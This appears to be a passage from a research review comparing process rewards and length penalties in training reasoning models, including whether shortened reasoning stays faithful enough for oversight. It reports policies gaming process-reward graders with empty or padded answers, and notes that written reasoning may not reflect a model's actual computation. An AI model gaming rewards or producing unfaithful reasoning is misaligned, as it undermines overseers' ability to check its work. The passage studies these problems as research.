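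Without a checker, the user might take a majority vote. Even if the attempts are independent, a vote among three short answers is right only 43% of the time when the wrong answers always agree, and 56% of the time when they never agree and the user breaks ties at random. Both figures are below the accuracy of the single long attempt. Short attempts are therefore most attractive for tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a working solution.

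Fatemi and colleagues give a reason to restart instead of continuing. A model can get stuck, for example in endless repetition, and more tokens are then unlikely to lead to a correct answer. They also found that correct answers were shorter than wrong ones in models that don't write long reasoning. On MATH-500, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when it was right and 1,107 when it was wrong. Differences in problem difficulty probably explain some of that gap.

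Very long reasoning sometimes fails to reach an answer. In Ren and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no response to 22.7% of the questions because its reasoning ran extremely long.

DeepSeek compared continuing a single attempt with running several in parallel, but only for agents that search the web. On the BrowseComp benchmark, V3.2 scored 51.4 when it had to stop at its context limit and 67.6 when it could clear its earlier tool calls and continue. Running several searches in parallel and choosing the one with the fewest steps gave a similar score but used many more steps in total. This favours continuing, at least when the agent can clear its history and the parallel searches are judged by a rule as crude as step count. It doesn't show whether the same is true of mathematical reasoning after training with a length penalty.

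### Whether shortened reasoning stays readable and faithful

Shorter reasoning may be easier to read or harder to check, depending on what the model leaves out. Moonshot found that Toggle greatly reduced both repeated verification and mechanical calculation. Readers lose little when the model stops checking the same result repeatedly, but if it leaves out calculations, they must redo them to check the result.

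Mang and colleagues ran into this problem when they graded OpenAI's o4-mini by hand on a set of difficult questions. They judged the written reasoning faulty in 12 of its 25 correct answers, compared with 4 of 29 for GPT-5. But o4-mini's steps were often so terse or truncated that the graders struggled to assess them, so some of those 12 answers may have come from sound reasoning that the model didn't write down. This is an incidental observation about one model, and it doesn't show that a length penalty caused the terseness.

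Readable, correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network. When Mang and colleagues tested answers without working, the correct answer was among the model's 64 leading guesses for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, which gives some reason to take this concern seriously. In such cases, the written steps may partly justify an answer that the model already favours.

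A length penalty could therefore make the written reasoning more faithful, if it removes text that had no influence on the answer, or less faithful, if the network still does the omitted steps internally and the text becomes a less complete record. Accuracy and token counts are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two.

A better test would change a number in one written step, let the model continue and record how often the final answer changes to match. A developer could run it before and after training with a length penalty, on questions both versions of the model solve. Human graders could check the same solutions for readability. Without these measurements, there is little basis for saying that a shorter chain of reasoning is as useful for oversight as the longer one it replaced.

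### Conditions under which each reward has helped or harmed

The results differ a good deal in how firmly they tie an effect to the reward:

| Condition | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process score compared only among correct answers (PAPO) | Higher accuracy on mathematics | Controlled, several models |
| Problem-specific rubric as the only reward, for 200 steps | Far fewer miracle steps, longer answers | Controlled, small policies |
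| PRM or general rubric as the only reward | Empty, padded or irrelevant answers in several runs | Measured in training by several teams |
| Length cut-off with DLER's optimiser | About 70% fewer tokens at similar accuracy | Before and after, with several changes to the optimiser |
| Budget lifted on hard questions and in alternate phases (Toggle) | 25% to 30% fewer tokens at similar accuracy | Before and after, on a very large model |
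| Weaker length penalty (Speciale) | Higher accuracy, with 40% to 130% more tokens | Several changes at once |

Process rewards have helped when the grader could detect faults that the final answer didn't reveal, and when a wrong answer couldn't earn the reward. They can add the most once a policy solves most of its training questions. They have done harm when the policy could earn the reward without solving the problem, especially in long runs with a fixed grader. The DeepMind results suggest that a PRM may add very little when only the correctness of the steps matters and the model already learns from good human solutions.

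Length penalties have worked best when much of the text they removed was repetition and the training rule protected long answers to hard questions. They have done harm when small differences in length outweighed correctness, which can happen even on easy questions. DeepSeek's results suggest they may also reduce accuracy when a model near the limit of its ability needs the extra tokens. That loss may be acceptable in a product that answers mostly routine questions, but the developer of a model meant to attempt the hardest problems should test accuracy at token budgets well above the training budget before accepting the shorter answers.
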